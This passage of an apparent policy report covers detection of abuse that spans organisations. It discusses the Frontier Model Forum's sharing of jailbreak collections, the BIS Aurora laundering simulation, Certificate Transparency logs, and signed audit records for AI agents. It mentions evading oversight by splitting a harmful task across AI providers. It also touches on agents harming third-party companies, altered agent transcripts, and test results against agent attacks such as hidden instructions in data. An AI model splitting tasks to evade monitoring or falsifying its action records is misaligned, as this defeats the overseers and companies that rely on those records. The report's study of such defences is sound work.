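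In February 2026, the Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Information-Sharing of Frontier AI Threats and Vulnerabilities* reported that members had exchanged all three kinds, including collections of jailbreaks. It also announced plans for a pilot with developers outside the Forum. The update gives no figures, names no campaign and doesn't mention private matching. The Future of Life Institute (2025) had said the details of how the agreement was being used were unclear, and the update clarifies little of this.

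The best public evidence of providers cooperating on a campaign that spans them concerns *adversarial distillation*, in which someone trains a model on a rival's outputs in violation of the rival's terms of service. Bloomberg's *OpenAI, Anthropic, Google Unite to Combat Model Copying in China* (April 2026) reported, citing people familiar with the matter, that the three companies were sharing information through the Forum to detect it. The companies have a strong commercial interest in stopping distillation, so this cooperation doesn't show that they would share information as readily about a user who splits a harmful task between them.

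Developers also talk to governments separately. The Forum's executive director told a House subcommittee in June 2026 that many of them have voluntary channels with the US government, including its Center for AI Standards and Innovation (Meserole (2026), in *Testimony of Chris Meserole*). An agency that hears from several developers could in principle notice a campaign that no single developer can see in full, but Meserole doesn't describe any agency doing so.

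Hugging Face, JFrog and Modal don't belong to the Forum, so its member-only channel wouldn't have warned them about OpenAI's agents in July. The Forum's focus on leading developers makes sense for sharing jailbreaks, but the victims of an AI agent are often companies that don't build frontier models.

### Competition, privacy and secrecy

Competition law limits what rivals can agree on, and its application to AI safety is disputed. *Antitrust Uncertainty and AI Security Collaboration* (Schnabel and Crane, 2026) discusses a proposed US bill meant to keep antitrust law from deterring legitimate work on AI security. In *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate*, the lawyer Evan Miller argues that existing legal routes give developers more room than the debate suggests. Meserole asked for clear guidance on what companies may share under antitrust and export-control law, and said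 guidance on distillation would be especially valuable.

Much of the recent antitrust argument is about AI companies coordinating development and releases, rather than sharing alerts. A September 2026 lawsuit accuses Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google of illegally agreeing to slow AI development, according to Scripps News' *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (2026). The debate in the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) is also about rivals coordinating the release of new capabilities. Telling a competitor about a jailbreak is much easier to defend than agreeing on a release date. A joint decision to cut off a customer falls somewhere between the two, and is harder to defend if that customer is building a competing model.

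Privacy law restricts the identifiers that would be most useful for matching. Arpaci and colleagues note that EU, Canadian and Californian law treats internet addresses as personal information and allows exceptions for cybersecurity only where sharing is strictly necessary. Private matching could help a company meet that requirement, because it lets the company find common threats without handing over everyone else's data. It could also weaken the case for collecting readable logs where a private method works well enough.

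The Frontier Model Forum deals with secrecy by limiting what members may do with the information they receive. Its *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026) lists nine permitted uses, such as improving safeguards and planning incident response, all restricted to safety and security. It warns that companies will share less if they fear legal liability, regulatory penalties or losing ground to competitors, or if telling the Forum about a problem can trigger a duty to report it to a regulator. Meserole raised a related concern, that companies using government channels want to know when the public could gain access to what they submit.

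The amount of computation would hardly matter for the Forum's six members. With a threshold of three, they form only 20 groups of three, compared with more than 5,000 in an average hour of the Canadian test. They would still have to agree on which identifiers to compare, who would run the aggregator, and what each company could do to an account after a match.

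## Finding money laundering that no single bank can see

There is little published evidence on what AI developers gain by comparing records, but banks have had a similar problem for decades. Criminals move money through several banks because each bank can check only its own customers' payments. *Project Aurora* (2023), from the Innovation Hub of the Bank for International Settlements (BIS), an institution owned by central banks, simulated this kind of laundering and measured how many launderers banks would find alone and together.

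Launderers first put criminal money into the financial system, then move it around to hide its source, and finally spend or invest it. Aurora focuses on the middle stage, called *layering*, and on *smurfing*, splitting a sum into amounts small enough to avoid reporting rules. The two €9,000 bearing orders resembled smurfing, except that they stayed under the limit for a manager's approval rather than a reporting limit.

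### Four payments at four banks

Suppose a launderer wants to move €18,000 from account A to account D. The launderer sends €9,000 to each of accounts B and C, which belong to two *money mules*, people who pass on criminal money, sometimes without knowing it is criminal. Each mule keeps €300 and sends €8,700 to D.

```
              A              Bank 1, country X
      9,000  / \  9,000
            B   C            B: Bank 2, country X
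                             C: Bank 3, country Y
      8,700  \ /  8,700
              D              Bank 4, country Y
```

| Observer | Payments on record | Payments missing |
|---|---|---|
| Bank 1 | A to B, A to C | B to D, C to D |
| Bank 2 | A to B, B to D | A to C, C to D |
| Bank 3 | A to C, C to D | A to B, B to D |
| Bank 4 | B to D, C to D | A to B, A to C |
| Country X (Banks 1 and 2) | A to B, A to C, B to D | C to D |
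| Country Y (Banks 3 and 4) | A to C, B to D, C to D | A to B |

The suspicious pattern is the whole diamond, in which money splits and then comes back together with a small cut missing. No bank has records of more than two sides of it, and neither country has records of all four. The transfers that Banks 1 and 4 see could also be innocent, since A could be paying two suppliers and D could be collecting rent from two tenants. The mules' accounts look more suspicious because nearly all the money leaves soon after it arrives. A bank working alone can therefore catch some launderers, but even if Bank 2 caught B, its records wouldn't lead it to C.

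These pieces are easier to join than those of a harmful task split between two AI providers, because every transfer appears in both the paying and receiving banks' records with the same two account numbers.

### Simulated payments with known launderers

Real payment data is sensitive, and nobody knows for certain which customers in it are laundering money, so the Aurora team generated two months of payments among 155,250 people and businesses in six countries, with accounts at 29 institutions. A statistical model based on real domestic payments determined who worked for, bought from or sent money to whom. A simulator then chose each party's payments day by day. The team checked the results against real payment records and official statistics.

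The team also planted laundering schemes that lasted up to 14 days. In the layering schemes, money spread from one account through several layers of others and then converged on a single account, with a little less money at each step. Each payment record contained only the payer, the payee, the amount, the time, the payment method, and the countries and institutions involved.

The researchers tested three views of this data: each bank's own payments, all payments in one country, and all payments in all six countries. They compared five detection methods. The benchmark was a set of fixed rules, like those many banks use, that flag payments by features such as size, frequency and origin. Three other methods learned from payments already labeled as criminal or legitimate: logistic regression (a simple statistical model), an ordinary neural network and a *graph neural network*. The fifth, an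 isolation forest, looked for unusual accounts without labels.

A graph neural network treats accounts as points and payments as lines between them. It starts with a description of each account, such as the number and total value of the payments it sent and received. It then updates each account's description using the descriptions of the accounts it exchanged payments with, and repeats this several times. After two rounds, the description of D would include information about A, which is two payments away. If Bank 4 ran the same model alone, it would have a record of D's payments with B and C, but not of where B and C got their money.

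### How the banks shared protected data

The researchers then tested four arrangements in which banks work together without exchanging readable records. They first tried *homomorphic encryption*, which lets a computer calculate with data while it stays encrypted. But the encrypted payment data was too large to process, even with 70 gigabytes of memory.

As a compromise, the banks encrypted only the identifiers, so that a central server could tell when two records belonged to the same customer. They added random noise to the other figures before sending them, much as BinaryShield flips random bits. When the server flags an account, the bank that holds it decrypts the identifier and investigates. The team didn't test private matching.

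Some arrangements, such as FedIoC, also used *federated learning*, in which banks or countries share only their changes to a common detector. The false-alarm percentages in the table are relative to fixed rules used by each bank alone.

| Arrangement | What participants share | Launderers found | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each bank alone, fixed rules | Nothing | Up to 25% | Benchmark |
| Each bank alone, machine learning | Nothing | More than 50% | About 40% fewer |
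| Cross-border, unprotected | All payment records | About 80% | More than 75% fewer |
| Central national | Protected data within each country | About 60% | Nearly 80% fewer |
| Central cross-border | Protected data from all six countries | About 75% | 80% fewer |
| Hybrid | Protected data within each country, detector changes between countries | About 70% | More than 75% fewer |
| Decentralized | Only detector changes | Slightly under 70% | 40% fewer |

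Protecting the cross-border data lowered detection by about five percentage points. The protected data was still not anonymous, because anyone with the right key could identify the customers again. BIS also warns that attackers might reconstruct private data from changes to a detector.

### More data or a better method?

BIS's headline result is that joint monitoring found three times as many launderers as the benchmark and raised 80% fewer false alarms. That comparison changes both the method and the data, because the benchmark used fixed rules on one bank's data and the best arrangement used machine learning on all the banks' data. A bank could get part of the gain without sharing anything, since machine learning on a single bank's records raised detection from at most 25% to more than 50%. Pooling all the records raised it to about 80%, so the method and the data each account for roughly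 half of the improvement in detection.

False alarms follow a similar pattern. For every 100 that fixed rules raised at separate banks, machine learning raised about 60 at the same banks and about 25 with national data. Cross-border data reduced the number only slightly further. National data also made the fixed rules more efficient, so sharing data has some benefit even without machine learning.

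Still, the two gains depend on each other. Logistic regression and the isolation forest improved only a little with more data, while the graph neural network improved the most because it could use the connections between accounts. BIS cautions that the team trained all the models in the same general way, so the weaker ones might have done better with more specific preparation.

The value of sharing only changes in the detector is harder to judge because BIS's figures don't agree. In its detailed results, this decentralized arrangement found slightly under 70% of launderers, clearly more than separate banks using machine learning. But according to its summary, the arrangement found twice as many launderers as the benchmark, which would be about 50% and almost no improvement over those separate banks. Both approaches reduced false alarms by 40%. BIS reports that the decentralized arrangement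 improved each bank's own detection but could miss links between launderers, since no bank received another's payment data.

The number of accounts found can also be misleading for criminal networks, because national arrangements found many launderers but only the domestic part of each network. In the diamond, country X might flag A and B without knowing that C had paid D.

These results probably make machine learning look better than it would on real data. The same team planted the schemes and chose the features for detecting them, every institution used the same data format, and no fields were missing. The patterns also stayed the same over time, while real launderers change their methods when banks start to catch them. But the models weren't tuned for best performance, which would lower their results. BIS says pilots with real data are needed to measure the actual effect.

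The potential benefit is large because banks waste so much work on false alerts, which BIS cites estimates put at 90–95% of the total. If 950 of a bank's 1,000 alerts were false, Aurora's best result would mean 150 correct alerts instead of 50 and 190 false ones instead of 950, raising the share of correct alerts from 5% to about 44%. *Project Hertha* (2025), BIS's follow-up with the Bank of England, explored how the operator of a payment system, which already has payments from many banks, could look for money laundering networks using as little data as possible.

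### The Dutch utility that ran out of law

Ropes & Gray's *Transaction Monitoring Netherlands* (2020) describes how five Dutch banks tried joint monitoring with real payments. In July 2020 they set up a company of that name, TMNL, expecting parliament to amend the law to allow collective monitoring. The banks sent TMNL the times, amounts and destinations of business customers' payments. They first disguised company names and account numbers, so TMNL couldn't identify a customer without the bank's key. The banks left out private customers' payments, so TMNL would not have seen two mules using personal accounts.

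The government drafted a bill to give TMNL firmer legal ground. According to ACAMS's *Dutch banks forge ahead with joint transaction monitoring*, the bill would have let banks exchange details of all transactions and lifted a ban on outsourcing their monitoring. The EU was also preparing an anti-money-laundering regulation. Mondaq's *Joint approach to money laundering by Dutch banks under fire* describes a February 2024 Dutch newspaper report that TMNL couldn't continue in its current form, because the EU rules permit joint investigations only under strict conditions.

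In July 2024 the banks decided to wind down TMNL (O'Donoghue, 2024, *Shock as Dutch banks’ AML coalition, TMNL winds down operations*). The Dutch financial intelligence unit, which receives banks' reports of suspicious transactions, called the decision "premature" (O'Donoghue, 2024, *Dutch FIU laments ‘premature’ wind down of TMNL*).

The national bill didn't save the project. Regulation Tomorrow's *The Netherlands introduces ban of cash payments of EUR 3,000 or more* (2025) explains that the law published in October 2025 kept only the cash ban. Legislators dropped joint monitoring and wider data sharing because of the EU regulation, which takes effect in mid-2027, still more than six months away as of December 2026. The EU rules may allow a successor to the project, since Projective Group's *EU-Anti-Money Laundering Framework Alert* (2025) points to new partnerships for sharing information.

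Disguising the data didn't solve the legal problem, which was whether banks were allowed to monitor payments jointly at all. The banks had built the system before that question was settled.

### COSMIC starts from suspicion

Singapore did this in the opposite order, passing a law in 2023 before launching its platform, COSMIC, on April 1, 2024. The Monetary Authority of Singapore (MAS), the country's central bank and financial regulator, developed it with six major commercial banks. Rahmat Lim & Partners' *Financial Services and Markets (Amendment) Act 2023* says sharing was voluntary at first and covered three risks: misuse of companies and other legal entities, misuse of trade finance, and financing of weapons of mass destruction.

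COSMIC lets a bank share information about a customer only if the customer shows several warning signs and meets set thresholds. Because it doesn't pool everyone's payments, it exposes far fewer innocent customers than Aurora's central arrangements would, but some bank must become suspicious first. If the accounts in the diamond belonged to companies and Bank 2 found enough warning signs at B, it could share them with Bank 4, which might then examine D and find C. If the companies waited a few weeks between payments, perhaps none would meet the thresholds at any bank, and the diamond would stay hidden.

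In COSMIC's first year, banks closed more than 1,150 suspicious accounts and detected two suspicious networks, according to *S’pore tough on financial crime but some improvements needed* (Sun, 2026). These figures show that banks use the platform, but they can't be compared with Aurora's. Nobody knows how many launderers the banks missed, and closing an account doesn't prove that its owner committed a crime. The figures also don't separate out accounts that a bank would have closed without COSMIC.

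Banks' limited ability to notice suspicious customers constrains detection. The Financial Action Task Force (FATF), which sets international standards against money laundering, found in its *Mutual Evaluation of Singapore* (2026) that most financial institutions there reported suspicious transactions mainly after bad press or contact from the authorities. Some had started using network analysis to find cases themselves.

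The FATF recommended expanding COSMIC. *Singapore Expands Financial Crime Information-Sharing Network* (Singapore Polytechnic, August 2026) reported that COSMIC would add more major banks and cover more types of risk over the next two years. *Bill passed to establish platform for financial institutions to share information* (Rahmat Lim & Partners) notes that MAS had earlier planned to make sharing mandatory in higher-risk cases. The expansion keeps safeguards against excessive *de-risking*, where banks drop customers to avoid trouble. These safeguards matter more as membership grows, because a mistaken warning could lead every major bank to close a business's accounts.

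Singapore is also considering monitoring that would look for patterns across banks. MAS will begin a study in early 2027 for an industry-wide AI system to detect scams, according to *Singapore working towards industry-wide AI system to detect scams across banks* (Zaidi, 2026).

### From bank accounts to agents

Aurora's results suggest that AI companies should improve their own detectors before demanding one another's logs, since better methods helped even when banks shared nothing. Exchanging only detectors would miss split tasks, as private matching does, because neither connects a task's parts.

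Aurora's data was more uniform than agent records usually are. Every payment has an amount, a payer and a payee, and banks are moving to a common message format, ISO 20022. An agent's action may be a tool call, a changed file or a paragraph of text, and even the standard names for recording such actions are still changing. Two companies would have to agree on what counts as the same kind of action before they could learn much from a graph of their combined records.

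Banks must also identify their customers. An account may belong to a money mule or a shell company, but investigators have a legal name to start from. AI providers often don't have even a name, and thousands of agents can run under one account. Showing all of those agents as a single point on a graph hides how they work together, but giving each agent its own point may not show who controls them.

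Banks are legally required to report suspicious transactions, usually to one national agency, which can compare reports from banks that don't share information with each other. Companies running agents generally don't have to report individual suspicious actions. But applying the banks' requirement to them would have a drawback. BIS notes that banks afraid of penalties report too much, which takes up the authorities' time.

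Money is also easier to trace than information. The €9,000 that reaches B has left A, and if B passes most of it on, the amounts help show that the payments are connected. But an agent that posts a password on a message board still has it, and any number of other agents can copy it without a transfer between accounts. Someone who splits a harmful task between providers can also combine the answers on their own computer, so no provider has a record of the last step.

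The comparison is closest when agents handle money. Singapore's new AI plans include safe payments by agents, as Chiang (2026) reports in *S’pore unveils AI missions to fight financial crime, improve SME financing*. Existing bank monitors could check such payments for the diamond or for smurfing. In the bearing purchase, the monitors would show which company paid, but not which of its agents gave the instruction.

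## Public certificate logs and signed records of agent actions

To tie an action to one agent, and not just to the company that runs it, businesses need records that the agent has signed and that nobody can change without detection. A *digital signature* is a code that only the holder of a secret *private key* can produce for a given text, and that anyone can check with the matching *public key*. The web already combines signatures with public logs on a large scale to monitor website certificates.

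A *certificate* is a signed statement that a public key belongs to a particular website. Organizations called *certification authorities* (CAs) issue certificates, and a browser accepts one from any CA it trusts. If a single trusted CA gives an attacker a certificate for the pump manufacturer's website, browsers will treat the attacker's copy of the site as genuine. *Certificate Transparency Version 2.0*, by Laurie, Messeri and Stradling, specifies a system called *Certificate Transparency* that makes such a certificate hard to hide, though it doesn't prevent a CA from issuing one. CAs submit their certificates to public logs, and website owners or monitoring services search the logs for certificates that the owners never ordered.

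### Eight certificates in a hash tree

Most users of a log can't download all of it, so its operator summarizes the contents in a single hash. Changing even one character of the data produces a different hash. The operator hashes each certificate, then hashes the results in pairs until only one hash, the *root*, remains. With eight certificates, this *hash tree* is:

```
                      Root
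              /                 \
          H1–4                   H5–8
         /    \                 /    \
     H1–2      H3–4         H5–6      H7–8
     /  \      /  \         /  \      /  \
    H1  H2    H3  H4       H5  H6    H7  H8
```

H4 is the hash of certificate 4, and H3–4 is the hash of H3 and H4 together. The operator regularly publishes a *signed tree head*, which contains the number of entries, the time, the root and the operator's signature.

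An *inclusion proof* shows that a certificate is in the log. For certificate 4, the operator sends H3, H1–2 and H5–8. The website's owner hashes the certificate to get H4 and combines it with H3 to get H3–4. Combining that with H1–2 gives H1–4, and combining H1–4 with H5–8 gives a root. If this root matches the signed one, the certificate is in the log. The proof takes three hashes for a log of eight entries and about 30 for a log of a billion.

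A *consistency proof* shows that the log has only grown. Suppose a monitor kept the tree head from when the log had six entries and its root was the hash of H1–4 and H5–6. When the log has eight entries, the operator sends H1–4, H5–6 and H7–8. The monitor rebuilds the old root from the first two and the new root from all three. If both match the signed versions, the first six certificates are still there, unchanged and in the same order.

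### Two histories from one log

Both proofs can succeed while the operator deceives everyone. For example, the operator could work with a corrupt CA to keep two versions of certificate 6, then send one to monitor A, which works for the pump manufacturer, and the other to monitor B.

| | Monitor A | Monitor B |
|---|---|---|
| Certificate 6 | An ordinary certificate for a bakery | A forged certificate for the pump manufacturer |
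| Signed root for eight entries | Root X | Root Y |
| Inclusion proof for certificate 6 | Valid for root X | Valid for root Y |
| Consistency with the first four entries | Valid | Valid |

The operator can continue this indefinitely by adding new certificates to both versions. Monitor A never receives the forgery, and monitor B may not know that the pump manufacturer didn't order it. But if the monitors compare tree heads for logs of the same size, they find two different roots, both signed by the operator. If the tree heads cover different numbers of entries, the monitors can ask for a consistency proof, which the operator can't produce. In Tripakis and Rudie's terms, the deception is jointly observable although neither monitor can detect it alone.

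Laurie and colleagues acknowledge this weakness and conclude that users have to trust each log. *Think Global, Act Local* (2020) states explicitly that, to remedy this, users must learn about other people's tree heads from a source other than the log's own server.

Browsers do very little checking of the logs themselves. Under Google's *Chrome Certificate Transparency Policy*, the browser checks that a certificate comes with signed timestamps from logs. A timestamp is only the log operator's promise to add the certificate, which Chrome requires the operator to do within 24 hours. Educated Guesswork's *A hard look at Certificate Transparency*, a 2023 blog post, reports that browsers were originally meant to exchange tree heads, but that no browser seems to have implemented this. Chrome instead checks a small sample of timestamps against Google's own copy of the logs. It also requires timestamps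 from two or three logs, so an attacker would need more than one dishonest operator.

Specialist monitors can compare tree heads more easily because they are fewer and follow the logs continuously. Google runs one that checks certificate inclusion and tree consistency (Acer, 2025, *How Chrome Monitors CT Logs*). Before Chrome accepts a new log, Google also tests whether the log gives the same history from every point of view (Google, *Certificate Transparency*). Much of the public's protection therefore depends on Google.

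On February 28, 2017, an outage at Amazon disrupted the backups of a log belonging to Venafi, a security company. The log's server restored an outdated copy and signed a tree head that conflicted with the log's earlier history. In *Venafi has produced inconsistent STHs*, Ayer (2017) reported that Venafi couldn't supply a valid consistency proof between that tree head, covering 90,161 entries, and a later one covering 90,167. Venafi said it had served the bad tree head to nine monitors for about two minutes.

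Ayer didn't need another monitor's help because Venafi returned to the original history, so the same monitor received both versions. A dishonest operator would have shown each monitor only one version. Laurie, who helped design Certificate Transparency, argued against disqualifying the log if Venafi could show that no certificate was missing. Ayer replied that every automatic checker that encountered the bad tree head would raise an alarm, and that building exceptions into all of them wasn't worth the complexity.

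Newer logs use *witnesses*, independent servers that sign a tree head only if it extends the last one they signed. If users require signatures from several witnesses, an operator can't maintain two histories unless enough witnesses sign both. Witnesses don't evaluate a log's contents. Transparency.dev's *Can I get a witness network* explains that a witness for a log of device software can't determine whether the software is legitimate. One early witness network covered logs for the Go programming language, Android and others. Sigsum, a logging project, has since released a ready-made policy that uses production logs and witnesses.

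### One signed request between two companies

Nguyen and Husain (2026), in *Agent Trust Infrastructure (ATI)*, use certificates to identify agents. Each organization runs its own CA, and partners exchange their CAs' public keys in advance. Suppose the pump manufacturer's purchasing agent wants to know how many bearings the supplier has in stock:

1. The buyer's CA gives the purchasing agent a certificate with its identifier, company, role and validity dates. The identifier is a hash of the agent's public key.
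2. The agent signs the stock request with its private key and attaches the certificate.
3. The supplier's monitor, a program outside the sales agent's model, checks the signature. It also checks that the buyer's CA issued the certificate, that the certificate is still valid and that the supplier hasn't cut off the buyer.
4. The monitor confirms that the supplier's own agent is running the approved model, tools and instructions.
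5. When the sales agent calls a tool, the monitor checks whether the buyer may make that request. Outsiders may read the supplier's records but not change them, so the stock lookup passes. An order would fail unless the supplier relaxed this rule.
6. The monitor adds the lookup to the supplier's log.

| Field | Contents of the new entry, number 212 |
|---|---|
| Requesting agent | The purchasing agent's identifier |
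| Model that acted | The sales agent's model |
| Time and tool | 9:12:04, stock lookup |
| Arguments | A hash of the details of the lookup |
| Previous entry | The hash of entry 211 |
| Signature | Made with the supplier's CA key |

In a *hash chain*, each entry contains the hash of the previous entry. If someone alters entry 211, its hash no longer matches the one stored in entry 212, and an auditor who recomputes the hashes will find the mismatch.

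Nguyen and Husain tested the design in a simulated group of eight organizations, each with five agents in roles such as admissions and financial aid. They tried 14 attacks on five models, using five wordings and three repetitions of each. They added the checks one group at a time, and a panel of five models judged whether each attack had been stopped.

| Attack | Stopped without checks | Stopped with all checks |
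|---|---|---|
| An outsider without credentials requests a record | 20% | 100% |
| Someone secretly replaces the approved model | 0% | 100% |
| Someone submits an already processed transaction again | 15% | 75% |
| One organization tells another to change its records | 15% | 71% |
| Data contains hidden instructions | 51% | 52% |
| Private data from two offices goes into one profile | 31% | 32% |
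| All 14 attacks | 43% | 84% |

Without the checks, an attack failed only when a model happened to refuse it. Ordinary tasks succeeded about as often with the checks (92%) as without them (91%), and the checks added about 174 microseconds per request. The log also flagged the combination of data from two offices for later review, which the monitor couldn't block because some legitimate tasks look the same.

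The perfect scores mostly confirm that the code works as Nguyen and Husain intended, since a program that rejects unsigned requests will stop an attacker who can't sign. The overall figure depends on which attacks they chose and includes some values they inferred from the design without running trials. For the 11 attacks they tested at every stage, the share stopped rose from 40% to 80%. The agents also used small or old models, such as GPT-4o-mini and Claude 3 Haiku.

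The simulation is weakest at the boundary between companies. All eight organizations ran in one process and wrote to one shared log, so the experiment gives no evidence about reconciling two companies' separate logs. The monitor checked a requester's certificate where the request first entered the group. When one organization's agent then contacted another's, the only entry check was whether the partner had been cut off.

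Nguyen and Husain also didn't build public logs for agents' certificates. If someone steals the pump manufacturer's CA key, they can create certificates for fake purchasing agents, and the manufacturer has no public list where it could spot them.

### Receipts from the receiving service

Most monitoring products for agents record events inside the agent's software or on its operator's servers. A dishonest operator can sign a false record. *CATP* (2026) describes a design in which the agent's host issues signed receipts of its authorization decisions, and states that a receipt can't prove the host was honest.

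In *Notarized Agents*, Figuera (2026) proposes that the service receiving an agent's call should sign a receipt for it. In the protocol, Sello, the agent presents an authorization token that contains its owner's public encryption key. After handling the call, the service records the type of action, the result, the time, and hashes of the input and output. It encrypts the receipt so that only the owner can read it, signs it, and submits it to a public log. The owner finds the receipt by searching the log for a hash of the token. The agent can't forge the receipt because it doesn't have the service's signing key.

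Figuera compares Sello with seven related systems and concludes that the receiving service does not sign in any of them. But Figuera also writes that in Signet, one of the seven, the tool server signs its responses with a separate key, which seems to contradict that conclusion.

A receipt is still only the receiver's account, and the strongest evidence combines it with the sender's signature:

| Record | What it supports | What it leaves open |
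|---|---|---|
| Request signed by the sender's agent | Someone with the agent's key made this request | Whether the request arrived |
| Entry in the sender's log | The sender recorded this action | Whether the receiver agrees |
| Receipt signed by the receiver | The receiver says it handled this call | Whether the agent really made it |
| Signed request and matching receipt | Each side's key confirms its part | Whether there were other requests |

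Alshammari and Bahsi (2026), in *Policy-Controlled Offline-Verifiable Accountability for Cross-Organization Agent Messaging*, package such evidence so that a reviewer can check it later without access to either company's systems. If a policy requires proof that a message was received, their program accepts only a receipt signed by the receiver, not a log entry. They built 1,200 valid packages from 300 synthetic healthcare cases, and the program rejected all 17 faulty examples in a separate test. The program verifies that the evidence is sufficient under the chosen policy, but not that an agent's decision was right.

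### An order that the buyer's log omits

Suppose the supplier accepts orders from outside agents. The purchasing agent orders 400 bearings and later raises the order to 600, but the buyer's log doesn't include the change.

| Time | Buyer's log | Supplier's receipts |
|---|---|---|
| 9:15 | Entry 1: request a quote | Request for a quote |
| 9:30 | Entry 2: order 400 bearings, with the hash of entry 1 | Order for 400 |
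| 11:20 | | Order raised to 600 |
| 11:45 | Entry 3: close the task, with the hash of entry 2 | |

An auditor who checks only the buyer's chain finds nothing wrong. Entry 3 correctly contains the hash of entry 2, because the software never made an entry for the change. If the software had made that entry and someone had later deleted it, the closing entry would contain the hash of a missing entry and the check would fail.

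The supplier's third receipt exposes the omission, but the supplier could have invented the receipt to sell another 200 bearings, so the buyer should ask for the original request. Sello's receipt contains only a hash of the request, so the supplier has to keep the signed original too. If the purchasing agent's signature on it is valid and its hash matches the receipt, someone with the agent's key asked for 600. Either the agent's software failed to log the request or someone else used the key. Comparing ordinary service records could reveal the same discrepancy, but the two signatures also let the supplier prove its version to an arbitrator.

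### What a valid chain leaves out

*Log completeness* means that every relevant action has an entry. A hash chain can't establish this, because its hashes cover only the entries that someone wrote. *Agent Flight Recorder* (Bindschaedler, Botha and Siebenbrunner, 2026) explicitly excludes completeness from its goals. In *NovaFabric* (Seyedkazemi Ardebili, 2026), a recorder captured every expected model call and MCP tool call in ten test scenarios, but only about 65% of the evidence streams those scenarios called for, because it didn't yet support some kinds of event. A chain can also preserve an entry that was false from the start, like those in the altered OpenAI transcripts.

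If the buyer deletes the last 20 entries of a valid chain, the remaining ones still match. Nguyen and Husain's log test missed this kind of deletion because nothing recorded how long the chain should be. Giving another party the latest hash at regular intervals makes such deletions detectable. If the supplier or a witness holds the hash of entry 500, the buyer can't later present a log that ends at entry 480 without being caught. Deletions of entries added since the last exchange would still go unnoticed.

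Retrieval can also fail. Figuera points out that a log operator could return only 10 of an owner's 20 receipts, all with valid proofs, and the owner would have no sign that the rest existed. The operator could sign a statement that its answer is complete, or the owner could download the whole log. Services could also submit each receipt to several independent logs. Sello's first version includes none of these safeguards.

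Even with signed requests, receipts and complete retrieval, some cases remain hidden from the two companies:

| Case | What their records reveal |
|---|---|
| Both leave out the action | Nothing |
| The buyer's agent acts only on its own computer | Nothing, because no service issues a receipt |
| A thief uses the purchasing agent's key | A valid request in the agent's name |
| A thief has one key that signs both companies' logs | Two matching histories, which may both be false |

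A third party can sometimes supply the missing information. If both companies omit the increase to 600 bearings, the payment service may still have a record of the extra money, and a stock count may show that 200 bearings are missing. Neither check would help if the agents had exchanged a password instead.

Stolen keys are harder to deal with because they produce genuine signatures. In Nguyen and Husain's design, the same CA key issues certificates and signs the log, so one theft would let an attacker create agents and rewrite the record of their actions. Separate keys would limit the damage. Hashes given to outside witnesses before the theft would also protect older entries, but nothing would guarantee that new ones were true.

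### Privacy, cost and keys

Companies may object that public records would expose their business relationships. Encryption hides the contents of Sello's receipts, but anyone can see which service signed each one, and anyone with an agent's token can find all the receipts linked to it. Nguyen and Husain say their certificates and logs could reveal which organizations deal with each other. Their log stores hashes of a tool's arguments instead of the text, but outsiders can guess the arguments and check their guesses against the hashes, as with BinaryShield's fingerprints.

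Bindschaedler and colleagues limit what an audit reveals by encrypting the contents of each event under a separate key, so a company can open three disputed events out of a thousand without revealing the others. This works if the company cooperates, but if a court orders it to hand over the key for a whole batch, the recipient can read every event in it. Figuera suggests private information retrieval, which lets someone query a log without revealing what they searched for, but says it would add significant overhead.

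Creating and storing receipts takes little computing time or space. On a laptop, Sello took a median of about 0.45 milliseconds to create a receipt of 467 bytes. If 10,000 agents made 1,000 calls each, the receipts would take about 75 minutes of processor time and 4.7 gigabytes of storage. These figures exclude the network delay of submitting a receipt to a public log, which a service can do after it has answered the agent. Bindschaedler and colleagues instead publish hashes on a blockchain, so the parties don't have to agree on a log operator beforehand. This cost them $2.30 per 100,000 events.

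Persuading services to issue receipts is harder. Google could push CAs into Certificate Transparency because Chrome was widely used, but no company has similar power over the services that agents call. Figuera puts Sello's adoption in 2026 at zero, and suggests that regulators could require receipts or that payment systems could make them a condition of settlement. Tying receipts to settlement seems more practical for the bearing purchase, because the payment service already controls the money.

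Companies replace signing keys regularly, but an auditor may need to check an old signature years later. Alshammari and Bahsi therefore require companies to keep the old public keys, with dated records of who held them and when they were replaced or revoked. Their prototype doesn't automate this.

A thief can also backdate a forged receipt to before the theft. To counter this, Figuera judges each receipt by when the public log accepted it and rejects those that arrived after the key was revoked. Forgeries that reach the log between the theft and the revocation still pass. Owners who lose their decryption keys can no longer read any of their receipts.

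These measures assume that each agent has its own key, because a signature made with a shared key can't show which agent acted. *AI Identity* (Otsuka, Toyoda and Leung, 2026) cites a survey in which only 21.9% of organizations gave agents independent identities, while 45.6% ran them on shared API keys.

### Standards by late 2026

The standards for website certificates were the most mature, but version 2.0 of Certificate Transparency was still classed as experimental, and Google tested logs against the original version or a newer interface. A proposed successor, Merkle Tree Certificates, would have browsers check an inclusion proof and signatures from witnesses or mirrors, according to Transparency.dev. Google's *Cultivating a robust and efficient quantum-safe HTTPS* (2026) reported that the Internet Engineering Task Force, an internet standards body, had created a working group on logged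 certificates that can withstand attacks by quantum computers.

Otsuka and colleagues' April review rated only one family of standards, WIMSE/SPIFFE, as ready for use in identifying agents. These standards identify a running program but don't determine what it may do. The review rated MCP and A2A as partial solutions and found no standard that covered an agent's identity from registration to accountability.

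*An Architecture for Trustworthy and Transparent Digital Supply Chains* (Birkholz, Delignat-Lavaud and colleagues, 2026) is a general standard for logging signed statements, which the IETF published in June. Its companion programming interface was awaiting publication in late November, according to the IETF's page *Supply Chain Integrity, Transparency, and Trust (scitt)*. The page also listed 39 related documents, including many individual proposals for recording agents' actions that the working group had not adopted.

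The proposals differ on who should sign and who should keep the log. In *AI Agent Execution Profile of SCITT*, Emirdag (2026) has the agent's operator sign the records and an independent custodian log them, so the operator could still leave an action out. In *A SCITT Profile for AI-Agent Action Receipts*, Toraman (2026) warns that registering a receipt in a log doesn't rule out a second, conflicting history. Ruling one out takes consistency proofs and monitoring that the draft doesn't specify. Kuehlewind and Birkholz (2026), in *Agent Auditing Architecture*, propose combining such logs with evidence about the systems that produced the records, so that auditors can follow an agent's permissions as they change across organizations.

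## The Australian framework for agents that cross organizations

Signed records help establish what two companies' agents did, but someone must also have the authority to correct or stop those agents. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026) classifies systems of agents by who has that authority. Australia's Department of Industry, Science and Resources (2026) commissioned the report from researchers at Gradient Institute, an Australian research organization, and published a summary under the same title on August 10.

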